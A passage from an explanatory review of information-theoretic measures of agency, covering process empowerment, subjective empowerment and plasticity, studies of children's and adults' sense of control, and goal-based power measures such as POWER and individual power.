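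In the largest world, the two estimates are about 2.2 and 5.5 bits. They come from a learning algorithm and are not exact capacities. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) showed that the version of the algorithm behind these figures has a biased reward in random environments, which can lead the agent to settle on inferior behaviour.

Kwon traces the bias to a missing term for the probabilities of the environment's transitions, and corrects it by adding that term. But the corrected version treats the agent's entire path, including the final state, as the option, so the option determines the final state by definition. The mutual information between them then equals the entropy of the final state. An agent moved to a random cell by a dice roll would therefore score as highly as one that chose its cell.

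### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, wanted an exact closed-loop quantity to replace such bounds and estimates. For *n* actions from a starting state *s*<sub>0</sub>, they define process empowerment as

$$\mathfrak{E}^{PR}_n(s_0) = \max_{\pi_0,\ldots,\pi_{n-1}} I(S_n;\; S_1,\ldots,S_{n-1},\, A_0,\ldots,A_{n-1} \mid s_0)$$

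The agent has a separate policy for each step, and each policy may depend on all earlier actions and sensor readings. The formula measures how much information the actions and intermediate readings together provide about the final reading.

Tiomkin and colleagues stress that process empowerment differs from the feedback capacity of information theory. In the classical feedback problem, the sender learns what the receiver has received so far, and the receiver decodes the message from everything it has received. Process empowerment treats only the final reading as received and places the intermediate readings on the sending side, along with the actions.

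Two conditions characterise the best policies. The first gives the probability of each action after a history *h<sub>t</sub>* of earlier actions and readings:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) \propto \exp\big(F(h_t, a_t) + P(h_t, a_t)\big)$$

The term *F* is "future process empowerment", the information that the rest of the path will share with the final reading. The term *P* depends on how easily someone who knew the final reading could reconstruct the path so far, including the new action. Tiomkin and colleagues interpret it as how well the past predicts the final reading. An action therefore has a high probability if it leaves the agent plenty of control later and leads to a final reading closely tied to the path so far.

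The second condition is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each path once one knows the final reading:

$$q(\text{path} \mid s_0, s_n) \propto p(s_n \mid \text{path})\; p(\text{path} \mid s_0)$$

The equations are "self-consistent" because *F* and *P* depend on *q*, while *q* depends on the policies. To solve them, Tiomkin and colleagues extend the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Their version starts with random policies, calculates *q* from them, uses *q* to update the policy for every step, and repeats until the values settle.

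In a deterministic world, the starting state and the actions determine the intermediate readings, so including them adds no information. Process empowerment therefore equals open-loop empowerment.

In a random world, however, process empowerment can exceed the agent's influence. In the earlier lamp example, a coin toss turns the lamp on or off and the agent cannot affect it. The first reading predicts the final one perfectly, so process empowerment is one bit. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the effects of noise. They suggest a purer variant that leaves the intermediate readings out of the logarithm but still lets the policies respond to them, but say they have no comparable algorithm for it.

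If this variant means the ordinary mutual information between actions and final state, it also has problems. An agent that sets the disconnected switch to match the lamp would score one bit, even though the switch doesn't affect the lamp. In the coin game, the variant gives at most about 0.12 bits, because an agent aiming for a particular final state must choose its number based on the coin, so the result is hard to predict from the action alone. The table compares the measures in both cases.

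| Measure | Coin game (bits) | Lamp the agent cannot affect (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action, final state only | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of policy, final state only | 1 | 0 |
| Directed information, all observations | 1 | 0 |
| Process empowerment | 1 | 1 |
| Variant using actions alone | 0.12 | 1 |

In both cases, the second row correctly shows whether the agent can determine how things end. Directed information does too, but it would still be one bit in the coin game if the coin appeared too late for the agent to react.

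### The Windy Bridge

Tiomkin and colleagues tested process empowerment in three simulated worlds. The first, the Windy Bridge, is a grid with a narrow strip of land on the left and a large open area on the right. A three-step bridge with water on both sides connects them. Falling into the water is fatal, and empowerment there is zero. The agent can move in four directions, but the wind sometimes replaces its move with a step to a random neighbouring cell.

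When the wind interferes with 30 per cent of moves, open-loop empowerment falls as the agent approaches the middle of the bridge and rises again on the far side. Many of the fixed action sequences end in the water, so the measure doesn't reflect the value of the open area beyond. An agent that always moves towards higher empowerment therefore stays on the left. Process empowerment rises steadily along the bridge, so an agent following the same rule would cross.

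Averaged over all states, process empowerment at this noise level is 2.49 nats, or about 3.6 bits. The two measures are equal when there is no wind. Both fall as the wind increases, but open-loop empowerment falls faster. Part of the resulting gap probably comes from how process empowerment handles noise. If the wind pushes the agent sideways early on and the displacement lasts, it counts as information in the path in process empowerment but as interference in the open-loop measure. The gap may therefore overstate how much control the agent gains by reacting.

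### Empowerment cushioning

The other two experiments use empowerment to protect an existing plan. The agent has a preset rule that would solve a simpler, noise-free version of its task. With a certain probability, it instead takes the action that leads towards higher empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues call this "empowerment cushioning", because these actions keep the agent in places where it still has control and can continue with the plan. They suggest that designers could first solve a simple deterministic problem and then use cushioning to adapt the solution to a noisy one, for example when moving a controller from a simulation to a real machine.

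Both worlds are harder to control than the bridge. The agent has a velocity as well as a position, and its actions change only the velocity. Noise can push it to any of the eight surrounding cells.

In the Hallway, the preset rule moves the agent to the right, but a horseshoe-shaped obstacle stands in the middle. Without noise, an agent that follows only this rule gets stuck a third of the time, and adding either kind of empowerment gets it around the obstacle. When noise affects 20 per cent of steps, open-loop empowerment no longer does this reliably, but process empowerment still gets the agent past with the same planning horizon of three.

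In the Race, the preset rule drives the agent around a circular track, but in a few places it pushes the agent off the track to its death. Without noise, both kinds of empowerment can compensate for these faults. At 25 per cent noise, open-loop empowerment fails almost completely, while process empowerment keeps the agent under control.

| World | Noise level | Open-loop empowerment | Process empowerment |
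|---|---|---|---|
| Windy Bridge | 0.30 | Dips on the bridge, so the agent stays on the left | Rises along the bridge |
| Hallway | 0.20 | No longer guides the agent around the obstacle | Guides the agent around it |
| Race | 0.25 | Fails almost completely | Keeps the agent under control |

These results show that reacting matters most where a single mistake is hard to reverse. Where mistakes are easier to reverse, Tiomkin and colleagues say, noise reduces open-loop empowerment only gradually, which may explain why this simpler measure has worked well in many earlier studies. The evidence for cushioning is limited. The paper shows sample paths and maps of empowerment for small worlds designed to bring out the difference. It does not report success rates over repeated runs or compare cushioning with other methods for making plans robust.

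Process empowerment also takes a lot of computation. With five actions and five possible readings per step, there are 125 three-step action sequences but up to 15,625 three-step histories of actions and readings, and each history may need its own rule for the next action. Updating the policies for different steps in parallel saves time, but the number of possible histories still grows with each added step.

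The method also works only in discrete worlds so far. In continuous worlds, linear approximations greatly reduce the computation needed for open-loop empowerment, so that it grows only in proportion to the number of time steps. Tiomkin and colleagues expect a similar shortcut for process empowerment but have not developed one. They also expect reactive policies to matter when several agents interact, since each must respond to what the others do, but leave that case to future work. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) studies groups of agents in continuous worlds, but it starts from the open-loop definition, in which each agent's sequence of actions does not depend on what happens along the way.

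## Does it matter whether the world is random or the agent is ignorant?

An agent that does not know what its actions do can have as little control as one whose actions have random results. But the ignorant agent can gain control by learning how an unfamiliar device works, even though the world has not changed. Experience does not help if the results are random and the agent cannot see what determines them.

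### A lever with an unknown direction

Suppose an agent can push a lever up or down, and one position turns a lamp on while the other turns it off. The wiring never changes, but the agent thinks up and down are equally likely to be the position that turns the lamp on.

Wilson and colleagues call empowerment objective when it is computed from the true dynamics and subjective when it is computed from the agent's beliefs. The first measures the control an agent could have in principle, and the second measures the control it believes it has.

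The lever's objective empowerment is one bit, because each position leads to a different state of the lamp under either wiring. The agent, however, has to average over the two wirings:

$$p(\text{on} \mid \text{up}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12, \qquad p(\text{on} \mid \text{down}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12$$

Subjective empowerment is therefore zero, as it was for the earlier switch in an unidentified room, and the agent has no usable control. The agent then pushes the lever up, and the lamp comes on. Only one of the two wirings allows this, so the agent now knows what both positions do, and its subjective empowerment rises to one bit.

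The closed-loop measures from the previous section already account for this opportunity to learn. An agent that chooses both pushes in advance has no control over the lamp's final state, but one whose policy uses the first push as a test has one bit of control.

Now consider a second lever, whose direction a hidden mechanism redraws at random before every push. Each push reveals the direction for that push but gives no information about the next, so the agent still has zero bits of empowerment after a thousand pushes. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the first lever epistemic, or learnable, and the uncertainty about the second aleatoric, or irreducible.

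Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends partly on what the agent can observe. If the second lever had a window showing its current direction, the agent would have one bit of empowerment on every push, though the mechanism would be as random as before. Even "objective" empowerment therefore depends on what we choose to include in the state of the world. For the second lever, it is one bit if the state includes the hidden direction and zero otherwise. Without a window, zero better describes what the agent can do.

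An agent can also make the opposite mistake. If it assumes the second lever has fixed wiring, a single push will convince it that it has one bit of control when it has none.

| Lever | Objective empowerment (bits) | Subjective, before any push (bits) | Subjective, after one push (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction fixed but unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Direction redrawn unseen, and the agent knows it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
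| Direction redrawn unseen, but the agent assumes it is fixed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After one push, the agents in the first and third rows have the same evidence and beliefs, and they can tell their levers apart only by pushing again. A more cautious agent might start by treating a fixed lever and a randomly redrawn one as equally likely. Its subjective empowerment would be 0.19 bits after one push, 0.53 after three that all fit the same wiring, and 0.81 after five. A single result that didn't fit would prove that the lever was random and return its subjective empowerment to zero. But five pushes of the random lever will all fit one wiring by chance one time in sixteen.

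### Exploration in a simulated maze

Wilson and colleagues used a simulated maze to test the idea that exploring raises subjective empowerment. One arm of the maze holds cheese and the other gives an electric shock, with both arrangements equally likely. A cue at the bottom shows which arm holds the cheese. The agent makes two moves, and each time it can go left, go right or visit the cue. Once it enters either arm, it is trapped, and every further action produces the same observation.

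At the start, the agent expects cheese or shock with equal probability whether it goes left or right, so the two count as a single option. Visiting the cue produces different observations, so the agent has two distinguishable options, or one bit of empowerment. If it enters an arm, its empowerment falls to zero. After visiting the cue, it knows what each of the three actions will produce, and its empowerment rises to log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits.

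The simulated agent follows active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that should bring about the observations it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. It plans only one move ahead, so it cannot foresee that the cue will lead it to the cheese. It visits the cue anyway because the cue provides one bit of information. This raises its empowerment, although empowerment was not one of its goals.

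This is expected in general because channel capacity is a convex function of the channel's probabilities, so the capacity of an average of several channels is never higher than the average of their capacities. An agent that is unsure which channel it faces can therefore expect, by its own beliefs, that information will raise its subjective empowerment or leave it unchanged. Its subjective empowerment may still fall in a particular case, as when it discovers that a lever is random. The argument also assumes that gathering the information doesn't remove any of the agent's options. An agent that enters an arm of the maze also finds out where the cheese is, but it can no longer use the knowledge.

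The maze is a narrow test of the hypothesis. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs about how its actions work to the true probabilities, so it never has to learn or correct them. It is ignorant only of where the cheese is. If that location were held fixed, empowerment would be 1.58 bits from the start, because every move would have its own certain result. In this respect the maze is like the fixed lever.

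The outcome also depends on which observations the calculation includes. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent senses its position, its reward and the context separately. Each action then leads to a different set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has explored anything. Wilson and colleagues built a smaller maze to avoid this, and suggest computing empowerment only over the observations that the agent has preferences about.

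They also distinguish what an agent could do from what it will do given its preferences. A footballer with the ball in front of an open goal could send it almost anywhere, but one who wants to score has only one real option. An agent's effective empowerment is the mutual information under the policy it actually follows. This is zero throughout for an agent that always visits the cue and then the cheese.

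### Plasticity

An agent that learns about its lever lets its observations change what it does. Abel and colleagues measure this with plasticity, the capacity they regard as the other half of agency. They needed a new quantity to define it, because ordinary directed information compares two sequences of equal length that both begin at the first step. Their generalised directed information allows any window from step *a* to step *b* in one sequence, and any window from *c* to *d* in the other:

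$$I(X_{a:b} \to Y_{c:d}) = \sum_{t=\max(a,c)}^{d} I\big(Y_t;\, X_{a:m_t} \,\big|\, Y_{1:t-1},\, X_{1:a-1}\big), \qquad m_t = \min(b,t)$$

Each term is the information that the chosen window of *X* provides about one element of *Y*, beyond what *X* before that window and all earlier elements of *Y* already provide. Without conditioning on this past, an event that preceded and influenced both windows would look like a flow of information from one to the other. The formula gives plasticity when *X* is the agent's observations and *Y* is its actions, and effective empowerment when the two are swapped.

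Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. In their framework, an agent is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next observation. The two definitions are the same except that actions and observations are swapped, so the flow from observations to actions is both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, each player's moves are the other's observations, so Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment. The result follows directly from the definitions, but it means in practice that no design can give an agent influence over an environment that does not respond to its actions.

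Their main theorem limits the sum of the two quantities. In the simplest case, where both windows cover the same *n* steps,

$$\mathfrak{E} + \mathfrak{P} \le n \cdot \min\{\log_2|\mathcal{A}|,\; \log_2|\mathcal{O}|\}$$

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions at each step and |𝒪| the number of possible observations. (The published bound counts a window from *a* to *b* as *b* − *a* steps, which would be zero for a single step. The proof needs the full count.)

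The proof starts from the conservation law, under which the two flows add up to the mutual information between the actions and the observations, given what came before. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence, and a sequence's entropy cannot exceed the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of symbols. So an agent with two actions has at most one bit per step to divide between steering and responding. To the extent that an observation determines the agent's choice, the agent isn't free to vary it.

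Abel and colleagues informally explain the theorem as saying that an agent cannot be surprised by a world it fully controls. Its assumptions make the theorem weaker than this may sound. It applies to one agent in one environment, with finite sets of actions and observations, and it limits effective empowerment, not the channel capacity that most of the literature computes. Both flows must also cover the same pair of windows, so an agent can learn in the morning and steer in the afternoon without conflict. Many agents are also far below the limit. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a write-up of a seminar by Abel, Hadi reports Abel's point that an agent low in both quantities can increase either without giving up the other.

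### Learning from a surprising environment

The fixed lever shows what the theorem captures and misses. The agent can make its first push at random to discover the wiring, then use the second to set the lamp. If it always wants light, its second push depends entirely on what it saw, so its plasticity is one bit. Its effective empowerment is zero because the lamp always ends up on. If it instead tosses a coin to choose between light and darkness, the lamp follows its choice, so its effective empowerment is one bit. Its plasticity is zero because the second push is equally likely to be up or down whatever the agent saw.

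Both agents learn the wiring and get what they want. Their scores differ because one agent's wishes vary more than the other's. Abel and colleagues mention a variant that measures the flow of information from observations to the agent's internal state instead of to its actions. That variant would give both agents one bit, and it seems closer to what people mean by learning.

The choice between randomness and ignorance also affects plasticity. Abel and colleagues show that an agent has zero plasticity in any deterministic environment, since each observation follows from the agent's own earlier actions and gives it no new information. If we treat the wiring as a settled fact, the lever is such an environment, and the agent has no plasticity even while it is learning. The one-bit figure above comes from averaging over the two possible wirings. The paper also notes that a deterministic world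 may look random to an agent that cannot remember enough of its past.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a hidden coin controls the light. The lever becomes more reliable in each room to the right, and in the last room it gives the mouse full control of the light. Plasticity is therefore greatest at the left end and empowerment at the right. If the coin's bias drifts over time, a mouse that stays at the right end will never detect the change.

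An agent can have high plasticity even when there is nothing worth learning, so the left end is not necessarily the better place to learn. For example, an agent that copies every flicker of a random lamp has high plasticity. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* describes agents that maximise plasticity. In a grid world with two rooms, one where every action leads to a random cell and one where moves always succeed, the agent heads for the random room. In a two-state world where one state offers control, it settles on a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. The work is preliminary and covers only very small worlds, but the behaviour follows from the definition of plasticity.

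The earlier collision experiment showed that maximising empowerment tends to drive an agent away from noise. Neither empowerment nor plasticity alone identifies the situation a learner should look for, where it lacks control now but could acquire it. Abel suggested at the seminar that effective exploration needs both in sequence, first enough influence to cause varied results and then enough plasticity to respond to them. In two-armed bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs, an agent that chose entirely at random had zero plasticity because it never used the results.

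At the same event, the psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that children seek gains in empowerment rather than empowerment itself, and so lose interest in a toy once they have mastered it. By that standard, the lever with fixed wiring is worth pushing once, but then becomes as uninteresting as the random lever because neither can provide any more control.

### Do people track anything like channel capacity?

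Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as a combination of how controllable outcomes are and how varied they are. People seem to care about both from an early age. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, review studies from the 1970s in which experimenters tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile. Three-month-old infants learned to kick to make the mobile move. In similar experiments, infants kept acting after they had largely stopped looking at the result, and they smiled when they caused an effect but not when it occurred independently of their actions.

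Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues then tested 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines, each with three slots, turn a star into another star, and saw three results per slot. One machine always made the same size of star. In another, the slot determined the size, with larger slots making larger stars. The third made sizes at random. The capacity from slot to size is log<sub>2</sub> 3 for the machine whose slots determined size and zero for the other two. Participants then chose which machine to keep if they had to "work to make new things".

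| Machine | Capacity (bits) | Children choosing it for work | Adults choosing it for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size every time | 0 | 31% | 18% |
| Size depends on the slot | 1.58 | 49% | 75% |
| Random size | 0 | 20% | 7% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 66.7 per cent, which is impossible alongside 75 per cent. Its own test statistic matches 6.67.)

Both groups preferred the machine with the highest capacity, which fits the hypothesis, but capacity explains their other choices less well. The other two machines have equal capacity, yet more people chose the consistent machine than the random one for work. When asked which machine they would keep to play with, more people in both groups chose the random one than for work. Children then split their choices almost evenly among all three machines, while 59 per cent of adults still chose the controllable one. Yiu and colleagues suggest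 that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, but add that children's answers may simply be noisier.

Participants also had to use the machines for new purposes. When asked for a star smaller than any they had seen, 46 per cent of children and 81 per cent of adults chose the right slot on the controllable machine. The paper puts chance at a third. This is weaker evidence of an interest in control as such, because only that machine could reliably produce the star. The mapping from large slots to large stars was also intuitive, so some participants may have matched sizes without judging how much information the slot carried.

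In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine had one controllable feature and one random one. On one machine the slot set the star's size while its brightness varied at random, and on the other it was the reverse. This time participants dropped 18 stars into the slots themselves. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73 per cent of children and 80 per cent of adults chose the one that controlled size. For making things brighter, 71 per cent of children and 88 per cent of adults chose the one that controlled brightness. People can evidently disregard a random feature when another one is under control, much as adding a second lamp that flickers at random does not change the calculated capacity. The two machines have equal capacity, so capacity alone cannot account for the choice between them, which depended on the goal.

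Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, examined how adults weigh possibility against certainty. They define the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that have not yet been announced. Their 71 participants learned a game set in rooms of three by three cells, where a gold coin appears at a random place on the edge. The 12 rooms differed in the number of available actions and in how many places each action might lead to. In each of 132 trials, participants chose which of two rooms they would rather be in, knowing that the experimenter would pick the best available action for them, so their own skill did not matter.

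Modirshanechi and colleagues propose degree-ℓ empowerment, which takes the highest probability with which any action could lead to each possible next state, then averages over the states. It is not a channel capacity. Values of ℓ above 1 favour states the agent can reach for certain, values below 1 favour having many states it might reach, and a value of exactly 1 amounts to counting distinct actions.

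This measure best explained the choices of 50 participants, and predicted more than 80 per cent of those choices. A simple count of actions did better for 17 participants, and a model with a separate value for every room did better for the other four. About two-thirds of the 50 favoured possible reachability and a third favoured certainty. People who reported a stronger belief that they control their own lives tended to favour possibility, but the authors say this link needs more data.

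The majority preference is hard to reconcile with channel capacity. For example, one room might have two actions that each lead to one cell for certain, while another has two actions that each lead to either of two cells, with no cell shared between the actions. Both rooms have a capacity of one bit, because the result always reveals the action, and both give the same chance of collecting the coin. Yet most of these participants would lean towards the second room, and a minority towards the first.

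People therefore seem to track the ingredients of empowerment without combining them as the formula does, and how they weigh them varies with the person and the purpose. Neither experiment settles the matter. Modirshanechi and colleagues did not include channel capacity among the three models in their reported comparison, and their participants already knew how each room worked, so the results concern known randomness, not ignorance. Yiu and colleagues did make people infer how the machines worked, but every machine in their first study had a capacity of either zero or 1.58 bits, so any measure that rewards both variety and reliability would rank them the same way. A sharper test would use partly reliable machines and let people keep experimenting until they had decided whether a surprising result was noise or a pattern they had not yet worked out.

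## How do measures of power that refer to goals treat unpredictability?

Measures of power that refer to goals fall when unpredictability makes an agent less likely to get what it might want, whereas empowerment falls when unpredictability makes the agent's sensor readings reveal less about which action it chose. The two often fall together, but the earlier switch that always does the opposite of what its label says is an exception. It keeps its full bit of empowerment, even though a person who trusts the label never gets the light they want.

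### Average value over possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to every state of the world. The optimal value *V\*<sub>R</sub>*(*s*, γ) is the total reward that the best possible policy can expect from state *s*, when a reward *t* steps ahead counts only γ<sup>*t*</sup> as much as an immediate one. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Their measure, which they write as POWER, averages this value over a distribution 𝒟 of reward functions:

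$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total, which would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

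Noise reduces POWER only in proportion to how often it interferes. Suppose a switch puts a lamp in the opposite of the intended state with probability *p*, and the lamp then stays in that state permanently, whether or not it was the intended one. With *p* = 0.1, POWER is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.63. The agent keeps 80 per cent of its advantage over an agent in a dead end, while its empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. POWER rises again as *p* increases above one half, returning to 2/3 when the switch always does the opposite, because the best policy allows for the reversal.

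The discount rate γ controls how much the future counts in POWER, as the horizon does in empowerment. When γ is near 0, only the next state matters, and when γ is near 1, POWER depends on where the agent can settle in the long run. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary, and give an example where empowerment alternates between odd and even horizons and never converges, whereas POWER always converges as γ approaches 1. In another example, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. They concede that measuring capacity over whole trajectories might fix this.

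POWER still depends on the choice of discount rate, γ. In one of the paper's small worlds, an agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state that sends it straight back. Its POWER is 0.67 if it cares only about the next step and 0.58 if it is as patient as possible. Patience also makes the POWER of different states more similar, as a long horizon did for the measure in the maze. If two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards.

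POWER also depends on the distribution of rewards. If the only reward is for being in the dead end, then the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove comparisons that hold for most ways of reassigning the rewards among the states. In these comparisons, one state has more POWER than another if its options include a copy of the other state's options. They acknowledge that irregular randomness can make such copies hard to find.

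Assuming optimal behaviour causes a different problem. Under some policy, the reader buys the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to credit the reader with the power to win. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a world where an agent can end up in any of five final states. Two of these states can each be reached only by one particular action out of an astronomically large number. To fix the problem, they replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random then scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6.

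In the example of the lever with unknown wiring, this version gives the agent a lower score while it is ignorant of the wiring, which seems right. The agent scores 1/2 before the first push, when it can do no better than chance, and 2/3 once it has learned the wiring. Standard POWER is 2/3 throughout.

### Adding up attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure called individual power that accounts for people's limitations. It succeeds the metric in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which roughly counted the "effective number of goals a human can achieve". They want AI systems to compute individual power, so it relies on a system's model of how a person would behave when pursuing each goal, including the mistakes they would make.

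A goal *g* is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability to attain it from state *s* follows a recursion:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g \\ 0 & \text{if everything ends at } s \text{ without satisfying } g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *s′* is the next state and γ<sub>*h*</sub> a discount rate for the human. The capability is therefore the probability that the person reaches the goal, with a deduction for delay. Individual power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

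$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Leaving delay aside, someone who can attain any of *k* goals with certainty has log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms. Some require that the names of the goals make no difference, that adding an unattainable goal changes nothing, and that the power a person has in two unconnected situations adds up. The most important axiom for unpredictability is a preference for reliability, which requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose a person's chances of attaining two goals change from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.3. The sum stays at 0.9, so power would not change if the exponent ζ were 1. The sum of the squares rises from 0.41 to 0.45. The axiom therefore requires ζ to be above 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend a value of 2.

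Their comparison with empowerment shows how this exponent works. For a single choice by a fully rational person, where every outcome counts as a possible goal, they prove that individual power is at least

$$\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S) - \zeta\,H(S \mid A)\big]$$

With ζ = 1 this is empowerment. With ζ = 2, the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action counts twice.

As a result, noise that leaves a person's choices intact can still reduce individual power. In the earlier example, a switch controls one lamp and a second lamp flickers at random, so empowerment is one bit. If the possible goals are the four combinations of the two lamps, the person can attain each with probability 0.5, and individual power with ζ = 2 is log<sub>2</sub>(4 × 0.25), or zero. If the goals concern only the lamp with the switch, individual power is one bit. The second lamp therefore reduces individual power when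 the goals include it, but has no effect on empowerment.

Human error affects individual power in the same way as noise in the world. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person chooses from a menu of *k* options and is *e*<sup>β</sup> times as likely to pick the option they want as any other. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, individual power is highest at about 19 options, where it is 2.4 bits and the person picks the option they want 53 per cent of the time. At 100 options it drops to 1.5 bits, because the person picks the option they want only 17 per cent of the time. Empowerment keeps growing with the menu and reaches 6.6 bits at 100 options.

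### Certainty without choice, or choice without certainty

The measures differ most clearly when a person must trade choice against certainty. In situation X, goal 1 comes about whatever the person does. In situation Y, the person can pursue goal 1 or goal 2, and either attempt has a 50% chance of success. Failure is permanent and looks the same whichever goal the person pursued. The table adds two situations for comparison. The POWER figures are again based on independent rewards between 0 and 1, including one for the failure state.

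| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Individual power, ζ = 1 (bits) | Individual power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: goal 1 always comes about | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Y: either goal, half of the time | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| A coin toss picks the goal | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| Either goal, every time | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

Empowerment is higher in Y than in X, because in Y the outcome reveals the person's choice half of the time. Individual power with ζ = 2 is higher in X than in Y, since log<sub>2</sub>(1² + 0²) is 0 and log<sub>2</sub>(0.5² + 0.5²) is −1. With ζ = 1 they tie, because someone equally likely to want either goal achieves the one they want half of the time in both situations. The preference for reliability breaks the tie in favour of X, where all the capability is concentrated on one goal.

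This result is odd if power means having a say in what happens, since the person has none in X. It is less odd under Heitzig and Potham's interpretation, in which individual power measures a balance between the person and chance, or "nature". The score is zero when the same outcome always occurs, because neither has any power. When chance decides everything, nature has all the power, and the score is as far below zero as it would be above zero if the person had full control. But the coin toss scores the same as Y, although the person influences the outcome only in Y. With ζ = 2, attempts in Y would have to succeed more than 71 per cent of the time for a free choice between two goals to score higher than no choice at all.

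The size of the gap depends somewhat on which goals the example includes, and much more on failure being final. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state, including the current one, to satisfy some possible goal, which keeps scores from falling below zero. With the starting state and the state of failure added as goals, X still scores higher than Y, at 1 bit against 0.81. If the person could try again after every failure, with γ<sub>*h*</sub> = 0.99 per attempt, the capability for each goal would rise to 0.98 and individual power to 0.94 bits. Unpredictability that only causes delay therefore reduces power very little.

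POWER agrees with empowerment here, but only because it includes goals that reward reaching the failure state. If failure always brings zero reward, POWER in Y falls to 0.33, below its value in X.

### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal *G* that a person pursues and the whole course of events ξ that results. It measures how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. With *N* equally likely goals, it cannot exceed log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. They prove a chain of inequalities:

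$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

*B* is a lower bound on goal revelation that depends only on individual power and the number of goals. Goal revelation is at most the directed information from the person's actual actions to events, which is at most closed-loop empowerment over the whole trajectory.

The proof is easiest to follow from the right. Empowerment is the highest directed information that any way of behaving could produce, so it is at least as high as the directed information produced by the person's actual behaviour. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so events cannot carry more information about the goal than the directed information from the actions to those events.

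The remaining step imagines an observer who guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal the events satisfied. This requires that no course of events satisfies two goals. The guess is right at least as often as the pursuit succeeds, which is at least 2<sup>*I<sub>h</sub>*</sup>/*N* of the time on average. Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits how uncertain the observer can remain about something they usually guess correctly. With *e* for the highest possible error rate, it gives

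$$B = \log_2 N - h_2(e) - e\log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{I_h}}{N}$$

as long as *e* is no worse than random guessing, and zero otherwise.

If a person can attain either of two goals 90 per cent of the time, and failures look the same whichever goal was pursued, then goal revelation is 0.9 bits, while the bound with ζ = 1 guarantees only 0.53 bits. In situation Y, goal revelation, directed information and empowerment are all half a bit, but the bound is zero. Noise therefore lowers the bound faster than it lowers the amount an observer can learn about the goal.

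### Useless influence and crossed wires

The chain holds in only one direction, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a counterexample for each way of reversing it. In one, a person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person has four possible goals, each of which is to be in a particular room. An assistant can either unlock the doors and freeze the switches, or lock the doors and free the switches. The person has three steps.

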